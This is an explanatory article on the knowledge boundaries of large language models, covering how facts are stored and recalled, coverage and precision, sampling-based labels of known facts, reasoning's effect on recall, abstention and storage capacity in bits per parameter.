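# What Language Models Know of a Domain, and When They Should Abstain

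## How do the facts a model holds differ from the facts a domain contains?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can often answer a question correctly without looking anything up, because it learned many facts from the enormous body of writing it was trained on. A field such as contract law, Arab history or the catalogue of emoji contains facts whether or not any model can produce them. A model lacks many of these facts, and some of what it asserts about the field is false. Researchers call the line between the facts a model holds and those it lacks its *knowledge boundary*. They study it largely to work out when a model should answer and when it should say that it does not know.

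In this research, a model "knows" a fact if it produces the fact correctly under some stated test. The word implies nothing about belief or understanding.

### How facts get into a model

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) describes a language model as a machine that takes in any text and predicts the next word. To answer a question, the model predicts the first word of a reply, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. In practice, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

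A language model calculates each prediction using its *parameters*, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. They start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely next time. Texts that mention the capital of France tend to continue with "Paris", so over many repetitions the parameters come to make "Paris" a likely prediction there. The model acquires the fact because it helps prediction, without anyone entering it directly.

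Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people, generated from sentence templates. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned only general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued before it began to link particular attributes to particular names. The researchers tested it on wordings it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. As soon as the model acquired facts about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about individuals who had never appeared in its training data.

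Training also loses a great deal, and Zucchet and colleagues compare it to lossy compression, in which a smaller file keeps only part of the original. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models called nanochat on questions with no supporting text, and then again with a passage from the models' own training data that contained the answer. Every model did much better with the passage, so for many questions training had not left the answer in a form the model could produce, even though the training text contained it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead trained models on anonymised text. On LAMA, a benchmark of short factual questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3 after ordinary training and 3.8 after training on the anonymised version.

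*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020) introduced the term *closed-book question answering* for answering from the question alone, with no article to read and nothing to search. What a model can produce this way is its *parametric knowledge*. Developers still measure closed-book performance, even though many systems now search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports testing its model on short factual questions without search, although the finished product has a search tool. The paper's reason is that search can supply a missing fact, but a model needs some knowledge of a field to write a good query.

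Nobody can read a list of facts directly from a model's internals because, as the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page explains, most of the units inside a model take part in several features at once, and few represent only one thing. Researchers therefore mostly find out what a model holds by asking it questions.

### Two sets and their overlap

The *domain fact set*, D, contains every fact in a stated field. M is the set of claims a model generates about that field from its parameters alone. Emoji are a convenient field because one body, the Unicode Consortium, decides which emoji exist and publishes the list.

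If a model asserts that the emoji list includes a tropical fish, that fact is true and lies in the overlap of D and M. Other facts lie only in D. According to *Unicode Emoji 18.0 Alpha Repertoire*, the Unicode Consortium's technical committee approved a batch of new emoji for a version due in September 2026. A model whose training text ends before the committee chose them cannot hold the facts about them.

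Falsehoods lie only in M. The best-known example in this field is the seahorse emoji, which has never existed, although many people on social media remember one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, answered as though the emoji existed and then struggled to produce it, and that Anthropic's Claude did little better. Newer models seem to have mostly stopped making this error. Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?* polled six models. Five voted that there is none, and the sixth, Kimi K2.5, gave a code point (the number that identifies a character to a computer) that belongs to a different animal. The poll is weak evidence of what the models' parameters hold, because at least one model cited web pages and the other models' votes in its reply.

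Finally, no one can know the answers to some questions, such as which emoji the committee will approve in 2040. These answers lie outside D, and they stay outside M as well if the model declines to answer. If it confidently names an emoji, that assertion is in M but outside D, like the seahorse emoji.

One question can show both that a model lacks a true fact and that it gives a false one instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but invented title, and none gave the right year. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes, so the false part of M is not simply a copy of errors on the internet.

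Two ratios describe how well the sets match. Writing |D| for the number of items in D, and M ∩ D for the items that M and D share:

coverage = |M ∩ D| / |D|

precision = |M ∩ D| / |M|

Coverage is the share of the field that the model knows, and precision is the share of its assertions about the field that are true. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model with about 12 billion parameters, on questions about Arab culture. Answering in Arabic without a reasoning step, the model was right 8.5% of the time, wrong 90.3% of the time, and declined to answer 1.1% of the time. Its coverage of the question set, judged by single answers, was therefore 8.5%, and its precision was 8.5 divided by 98.8, or about 8.6%. The two numbers are close because the model answered nearly every question. If it had declined every question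 it got wrong, its coverage would still have been 8.5%, but its precision would have been 100%.

Researchers must decide what to count before either ratio means much. Hardly any field has a list of facts as tidy as the emoji list, so they sample. Aijaz and colleagues drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and used them to represent the field. An entry for one emoji might count as a single fact, or as separate facts about its name, code point and year of approval. A model that is good at names and bad at code points would have quite different coverage under the two counts. It is also hard to decide what belongs in M, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Aijaz and colleagues asked each question eight times and counted a fact as known if at least three-quarters of the usable answers were correct, which is one of several possible tests.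 Questions drawn from D measure coverage, but to measure precision over everything a model asserts, researchers must collect and check its assertions, including those that no test question would have prompted.

### Three nested boundaries

The picture of two sets treats M as a plain list. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) refines this picture with three nested boundaries. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. For example, the set for the fact about the tropical fish includes "Is there a tropical fish emoji?" with the answer "yes", along with rewordings of that pair.

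The outermost line, the *universal knowledge boundary*, encloses everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer. D is the part of this region that belongs to one field. The line separates two failures that can look the same in a transcript. A model that cannot name the newest emoji lacks a fact that people know, and a document would fix this. No document could help it name the emoji of 2040, because nobody knows them yet.

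The *parametric knowledge boundary* lies inside that line. It encloses the facts for which at least one wording of the question gets the correct answer from the model with a probability above some threshold. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin et al., 2024) had earlier used much the same condition. The innermost line, the *outward knowledge boundary*, is stricter and more practical. It encloses the facts for which the model answers correctly on every wording that testers have tried.

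A model can store a fact and not always recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band first played there. Coverage can therefore be defined in two ways. Outward coverage is the share of D that tests have confirmed. Parametric coverage is the share that the model would recall in answer to some question, perhaps one that nobody has thought of. Parametric coverage can never be smaller than outward coverage, and nobody can measure it exactly, because that would mean trying every possible wording.

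Li and colleagues sort knowledge into four types, the last of which is knowledge that no human has. Their formal definition makes this type a subset of the knowledge that humans do have, so, read literally, the type is empty. The intended meaning is clear enough, and the error does little harm.

More seriously, the taxonomy has no place for falsehoods. All its types are types of knowledge, so the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists fits none of them. At best, one can list the true fact, that no such emoji exists, among the things the model does not know. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about the emoji would then get the same label as one that claims it exists, although only the second would mislead anybody. Li and colleagues discuss overconfident errors elsewhere in the survey, as a behaviour that follows from missing knowledge. They also say they leave the "unknown-unknown"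 undefined because research has barely explored it.

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a *delusion* if the model's confidence in it exceeds the average confidence of its correct answers on the same dataset. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model released in 2024, between 32% and 78% of the wrong answers on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA were delusions, depending on how confidence was measured. The low figure uses the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the high figure uses the probability it assigned to that answer being true. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it was substantial on every measure. Models prompted to refuse questions they could not answer refused less often where their error was a delusion than where it was an ordinary mistake.

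*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) places a question inside a model's knowledge boundary if the model can answer it confidently. By that criterion alone, the boundary includes questions the model answers confidently but wrongly. A definition that requires correct answers excludes them, but applying it requires an answer key.

### Confidence, abstention and probes

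*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines *abstention* as the refusal to answer a query. Saying "I don't know" is full abstention, and giving a disclaimer followed by a guess is partial abstention. A system may have reason to abstain because the question has no answer, because the model is too unsure of its own answer, or because an answer would conflict with human values, for instance by causing harm. Only the first two reasons concern knowledge. The first corresponds to questions beyond the universal boundary, and the second to facts in D that the model lacks.

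The obvious policy is to abstain whenever confidence is low. This depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration differs from coverage, which is how much of the field the model knows. A model that held only a tenth of a field could be perfectly calibrated, with high confidence on that tenth and almost none elsewhere. A lawyer who gets faultless answers from such a model on a few famous contract cases has therefore learned very little about how well it knows the rest of contract law.

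Many current models fall far short of that ideal. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares how often models abstain on questions they do not know the answer to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained less than 2% of the time in both Arabic and English. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 abstained 41% of the time in Arabic and 63% in English, so how often models guess varies a good deal between developers.

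A model's internal calculations may show where its knowledge ends even when its replies do not. A model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. A *hidden-state probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists, using questions they have already labelled as known or unknown to the model. Before the model starts answering a new question, the probe predicts whether the model knows the answer. Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random known fact above a random unknown one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. Aijaz and colleagues obtained AUCs from 0.89 to 0.95 on three models.

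That measurement used a sample with as many known facts as unknown ones, but real fields are seldom so balanced. If a model knows 100 of a field's 1,000 facts, a probe that passes 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones will pass 90 of each. Half the facts it passes are then ones the model doesn't know, even though the probe classifies 90% of all the facts correctly. How well a probe works in practice therefore depends on the model's coverage of the field, which users usually don't know.

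## When does a model count as knowing a fact?

Coverage can vary widely depending on what counts as knowing a fact. Calderon and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in several ways on the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The model could supply about 95% of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. It could answer ordinary questions on roughly 79% of them, but only about 62% if it also had to answer the same questions in reverse. That last figure rose to about 84% when the model could reason before answering.

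### Every wording, or at least one

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* turns its nested boundaries into formulas. For a single fact, let Q be all the question-and-answer pairs that express it, and let T be the pairs that testers have actually tried. P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the answer a to the question q, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The fact is then:

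- *prompt-agnostic known* if P(a | q) > ε for every pair in T
- *prompt-sensitive known* if P(a | q) > ε for at least one pair in Q, but P(a | q) < ε for at least one pair in T
- *model-specific unknown* if P(a | q) < ε for every pair in Q

Suppose a fact has only three wordings, and the model answers them correctly with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the threshold ε is 0.5, a researcher who tries only the first two wordings will classify the fact as prompt-agnostic known, while one who tries all three will classify it as prompt-sensitive. If ε is 0.95, both will classify it as unknown, although the model hasn't changed.

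Adding wordings to T can remove facts from the prompt-agnostic class but never add them, so outward coverage can only fall or stay the same. Because nobody can try every wording, researchers can show that a model holds a fact but can only gather evidence that a fact belongs in the unknown class.

Even a correct answer may not show that the model knows the fact, because the formulas don't correct for guessing. A model that answers "yes" to every question will get "Is there a tropical fish emoji?" right, regardless of what it has stored about emoji.

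### Counting correct answers

Researchers can seldom measure P(a | q) directly, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, each with its own probability, and most companies do not reveal the probabilities their models compute. Instead, researchers usually ask the same question many times and count the correct answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a method of this kind called SliCK. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet had training in following instructions. They therefore put four solved examples before each question to show the model what an answer should look like. Because the choice of examples can change the answer, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples. For each set they took one answer at temperature 0 and sixteen at temperature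 0.5. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest one. This gave 170 answers per fact, which determined one of four categories:

- *HighlyKnown*: all ten answers at temperature 0 are correct. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.
- *MaybeKnown*: some of those ten are correct. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan.
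- *WeaklyKnown*: none of the ten is correct, but at least one of the 160 answers at the higher temperature is. The model occasionally gave Scott McGrew's occupation correctly as journalist.
- *Unknown*: none of the 170 is correct. The model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County.

The four categories held 24%, 23%, 17% and 36% of the facts respectively.

One correct answer in 170 keeps a fact out of the Unknown category. Gekhman and colleagues reason that if a model sometimes gives the right answer, it must have some association with the fact. That is plausible for a place name like Punta Gorda, but less convincing for McGrew's occupation, because a model that knew nothing about McGrew would probably reach "journalist" within 160 tries by naming common occupations.

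Still, the categories predict later behaviour. After further training on other questions of the same kind, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test facts correctly. It answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown ones correctly when training stopped at the best point. The Unknown label was less reliable when it was based on fewer than ten sets of examples, since the model later answered more of those facts correctly.

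Aijaz and colleagues simplified the method for their much larger collection of facts. They drew their eight answers per question at temperature 0.7, with no solved examples. Below the 75% cut-off for *known* facts they set a second one: a fact with at least 25% of its usable answers correct is *weak*, and one with fewer is *unknown*. With eight usable answers, a known fact needs six correct and a weak one needs two. Three invented facts show how the labels work, and how other rules would treat the same answers:

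| Invented fact | Correct answers | Share correct | Label at 75% and 25% | Correct more than half the time? | Ever correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers finished the Port Callis lighthouse in 1871 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | known | yes | yes |
| The composer Ilse Marrant came from Tarnholt | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | weak | yes | yes |
| Petra Dovrin designed the Sessary canal | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | unknown | no | yes |

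Under a simple majority rule, the composer's birthplace would count as known. Under the 2024 method, even the canal fact would not be labeled Unknown if the model answered correctly once. Two studies that report a share of "unknown" facts may therefore be counting different things.

With only eight answers, a fact's label also depends partly on luck. If a model gets a fact right 70% of the time, the chance of at least six correct answers in eight is about 55%, so the fact would be labeled known slightly more often than weak. Aijaz and colleagues tested how stable the labels are by drawing eight fresh answers from one model for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known ones, but for only 59.6% of weak ones. A "weak" label therefore often reflects the particular answers drawn as much as the model itself.

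The way answers are marked also affects how many facts a model is counted as knowing. Aijaz and colleagues compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, which originally came from Arabic sources. In a pilot with 200 English questions, adding English names and alternative spellings to the list raised the number of facts counted as known from 6 to 30, even though the model's answers had not changed.

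### Encoded facts that a model cannot recall

The sampling labels don't show why a model fails. It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that the question doesn't elicit. Calderon and colleagues (February 2026) tried to distinguish these cases by giving models help with recall.

In their study, a fact links two named things, in the order the source text mentions them. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish group Love and Money records that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A *direct question* gives the first thing, Love and Money, and asks for the second, Paterson. A *reverse question* gives Paterson and asks for Love and Money.

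Two tests measure whether a model has *encoded* the fact. In the first, the model continues the article from just before the words "Bobby Paterson", which resembles its original training. The second adds a direct question after the same passage, because a model trained as an assistant might continue the sentence in some other reasonable way.

Four more questions measure whether the model *knows* the fact, this time without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English. The model answers every question eight times. Another model grades the answers, and the grade for a question q is

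g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

leaving out answers that are only partly right or impossible to judge. The definitions are then:

- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tests
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

Calderon and colleagues ran these tests on 13 models, each with and without a reasoning step before the answer, except that they always measured encoding without one. Nearly every fact fell into one of four groups. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of the models.

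| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded but not recalled, even with reasoning | Encoded and recalled only with reasoning | Encoded and recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The remaining facts, less than 1% for each of these models, tested as not encoded, but the model answered questions about them correctly with reasoning. It may have worked them out from other facts, or the passage tests may have missed that it had encoded them.

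GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts (25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5). Most of their errors on this set were therefore failures to recall facts they could produce with help. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second.

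Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, so the headline figures don't measure memory failure alone. A fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all of four others. If all six tests were equally hard and a model passed each one independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even with no difference between storing and recalling. This exaggerates the effect, because the results for one fact are unlikely to be independent in practice. A gap also remains in the fairer comparison that uses only the direct questions, which GPT-5 failed for about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

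In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of what they stored. The smallest model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, the 4B model 24%, and the largest 47%. Calderon and colleagues interpret their results less favorably, concluding that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. The share of all facts that a model encodes but cannot recall does rise with size, from 13.0% to 31.6%, but larger models also have many more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

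### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test uses passages that average 116 words. If a capable reader could infer the missing words from the passage, the test would measure reading ability, and the 95% to 98% figure would be too high.

Calderon and colleagues took several precautions. The passage stops before the answer and does not mention it earlier. They told the model that selected the facts to reject any answer a reader could guess. For example, "South Africa" would be easy to guess after a statement that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg. Three further rounds of automatic checks, one of them specifically to remove answers that were easy to infer, cut the candidates from 33,709 to 12,031. The models also could not reason before the encoding tests, so they could not work towards an answer in writing.

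The results also give some reassurance about the passage tests. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages do not let just any model infer the answer. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without reasoning but not encoded, so the tests seldom missed a fact that a model could recall unaided.

Neither point settles the matter for the strongest models, which are much better at inference than a model with a billion parameters. The instructions for the difficulty check include an acceptable example whose answer could be inferred. The passage describes a stadium in Athens that fell out of use in the fourth century and, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of some event. The missing answer is "first modern Olympics". The instructions note that the location is a hint but treat the answer as requiring specific knowledge. A well-read person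 who had never heard of the stadium might well get it right. A more direct check would use passages about events that took place after a model's training ended. The share it completed correctly would show how often the answer can be inferred from the passage.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a smaller hint, only the first token of the answer, and leaves the model to produce the rest. As a control, it also tries wrong first tokens that belong to the same type of answer and are equally likely beforehand. If the correct token helps more than a wrong one, the model must have had some association with the answer. One token can still narrow the options, especially when few names begin with it, but it gives away much less than a paragraph does.

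Even a perfect passage test would not settle what "encoded" means. The phrase "lost keys" in the title of Calderon and colleagues' paper suggests a single stored fact that the model can recall for some questions but not others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports experiments that switch off parts of a model and concludes that models often store a fact in a form specific to the task. On that account, a model might store what it needs to complete a Wikipedia sentence about Bobby Paterson but not what it needs to answer a question about the band. This would look the same as a failure of recall, but the remedy might differ because the model would have to learn the fact again in another form.

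### Reverse questions

Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A. This is called the *reversal curse*, and it appeared in 12 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models they tested have the link in both directions but cannot always produce the answer when the question runs against the order of the training text. To test whether models learn the link in only one direction, they offered four possible answers to each question. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

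This is good evidence that the models hold something useful about the reverse link, though multiple choice also lets them eliminate wrong options. In the example about Love and Money, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which anyone can rule out from the question alone. The two multiple-choice scores are not quite comparable unless the wrong options are equally easy to rule out in both directions.

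*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a similar contrast after further training on a specialist field. The model's score on TriviaQA, where it must produce the answer itself, fell from 65.0 to 44.0. Its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MedMCQA and MMLU, held steady or rose slightly. But the benchmarks cover different facts, so this comparison alone cannot show that the model still held the trivia it had stopped producing.

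The wording of a question had less effect than its direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the versions close to Wikipedia's wording with the conversational ones, and found no significant difference. The tests compared overall success rates, so this result is compatible with the survey's category of prompt-sensitive facts and with earlier studies in which rewording a question changed the answer. If a model knew 100 facts only in the first wording and another 100 only in the second, the two rates would be identical even though 200 facts depended on the wording.

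Including reverse questions has a large effect on how many facts count as known. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that didn't meet the definition of knowing failed only on the reverse questions. Someone who will only ask who a band's bassist is, and never which band a bassist plays in, could count those facts as known.

### What reasoning adds to recall

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics, where the intermediate steps lead to the result, but it also helps models recall facts, such as the name of a bassist, where there is nothing to work out. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. The difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps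 a model recall facts it has already stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how this happens. They used three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For each question they drew up to 100 answers and calculated *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

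pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A fact that a model gets right only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers, so pass@100 is a very lenient test of knowing, similar to the survey's parametric boundary. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement.

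A model can also pass a lenient test by varying its guesses. If it guesses a different year each time, it will eventually hit the right one, and reasoning might only make the guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues checked this by measuring how consistently models answered. In models trained to reason, reasoning increased the number of questions they got right nearly every time, which more varied guessing could not do. The Gemma 3 models from 4B upwards had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. Reasoning made their answers less consistent, so more varied guessing may explain much of their gain.

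Gekhman and colleagues found two ways in which reasoning helps. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Although this filler contained no information, accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

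The second is what Gekhman and colleagues call *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to produce. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. When the researchers removed the statement that gave the answer and supplied the other facts from that reasoning to the model with reasoning off, it also answered correctly. Filler of the same length did not have that effect.

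On both sets of questions, these lists of facts helped more than filler did. But the researchers removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so a list could still mention the answer in passing. Some of the benefit may come simply from the answer appearing in the list.

Priming can also do harm, because the model may recall false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the intermediate facts were true and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Much of this gap probably arises because hard questions produce errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, wrong answers were still more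 common with false intermediate facts, but the effect was much smaller.

Testing a model with its reasoning switched on does not reveal the limit of what it can recall. Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recall more facts when the prompt also tells them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or programming. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall even more.

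### Are the missing facts stored or absent?

Aijaz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They argue that the facts labelled unknown are missing from the models, not merely hard to extract. Across their five models, between 91% and 98% of these facts never appeared in any of the eight answers. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that models generated for unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

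Both percentages are partly a result of how "unknown" is defined. With eight usable answers, a fact counts as unknown only if the model gets it right at most once. At least seven-eighths of the answers to such questions must therefore be wrong, so most of the reasoning probably precedes wrong answers. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the definition accounts for some of the waste. The labels are also circular for the two models that reason by default, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B. Their labels come from answers given after reasoning, so any fact they reliably get right by reasoning is never labeled unknown.

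Aijaz and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing Gemma-4-12B with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The net gain in Arabic is less than 3% of the facts the model did not know without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues report a much higher 40% to 65%, but their figure covers only encoded facts, in models trained to reason. In their data, Gemma 3 12B recovered only about 18% of its encoded but not directly known facts when prompted to reason.

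The facts differ even more than the models do. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages and looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. Aijaz and colleagues chose a field in which they expected models to do badly. A model could easily encode 98% of the first collection and only a small part of the second.

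The tests also differ. Aijaz and colleagues asked one question per fact in each language, with no reverse questions, which makes it easier for a fact to count as known. But they required 75% of answers to be correct instead of a majority, which makes it harder. Most importantly, nobody has run anything like the passage test on the Arabic facts. Calderon and colleagues use that test to divide the facts that fail every ordinary question into those the model can produce when given the passage and those it can't.

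Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons to think the facts are absent. One is that eight attempts failed to produce them. But if a question does not bring out a stored fact, repeating the question is a poor way to find it. Eight attempts are also few. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100.

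The other reason is that a hidden-state probe can distinguish unknown facts from known ones before the model answers. The researchers trained the probe to separate facts that a model answers reliably from facts that it never answers correctly. The probe would therefore group a fact that the model stores but cannot retrieve with facts it never learned, so its success does not show whether an unanswered fact is stored. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that such a fact may be stored, and add that for practical purposes the failure is real either way.

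The two studies are therefore compatible. One shows that strong models fail to recall many facts they can produce with help, at least for prominent facts from Wikipedia. The other shows that smaller open models cannot answer most questions about a more obscure field, but it does not establish why. These smaller models may well lack most of the facts, since the small Gemma models did poorly on the passage tests even with easier material. The collection includes a supporting sentence from the original article for every fact, so researchers could test this by cutting each article off just before the answer and asking the same five models to continue it.

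## Why does a model hold only part of a domain?

How much of a domain a model holds depends on the model's size, how often its training text states each fact, and when that text ends. The effects of size and frequency are hard to separate, because larger models do better on facts that rarely appear in the text.

### How many facts fit in the parameters

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, and recording a choice among n such options takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. If the year is equally likely to be any of 500 years, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

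Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity with facts whose size in bits they knew in advance. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, drawing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to about 47.6 bits. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then used each model's remaining errors on names and details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3.

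Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens. With 2,048 equally likely tokens, each token carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They enlarged the training set until the total amount a model memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

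The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about its training strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, even though their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. Both teams measured capacity on models far smaller than commercial ones. The largest had about 20 million parameters in the random-string experiment and 500 million in the main biography experiment.

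If the lower figure of 2 bits per parameter holds at larger sizes, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. That is enough for about 1.6 billion founding years, provided the model stores nothing else and needs no space to record which institution each year belongs to. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they did not measure it. They put the two sources at 20.5 billion words, so their estimate implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

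### Why a small model does not know an encyclopedia

The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies only when each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The exposures can come from different documents. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large collection of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times. Few facts about a small town or a minor court case appear nearly that often.

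Real training text also contains much that a model cannot usefully learn. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies, drawn from 100 million other invented people who each appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. At 100 exposures, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. It recovered to about a third of a bit at 300 exposures and three-quarters of a bit at 1,000. A 7-billion-parameter model that behaved the same way would store about 350 million bits of the useful facts at 100 exposures, far below the ceiling of 14 billion.

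Not all extra text does this damage. When the other seven-eighths repeated information about only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting each Wikipedia passage with the site's address, which would let a model learn which sources are worth storing.

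A model's ability to recall a fact also depends on seeing it worded in more than one way. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li cite, models trained on a single fixed version of each biography encoded the facts and could recite the text, but could answer almost no questions about it.

### Facts that training text seldom mentions

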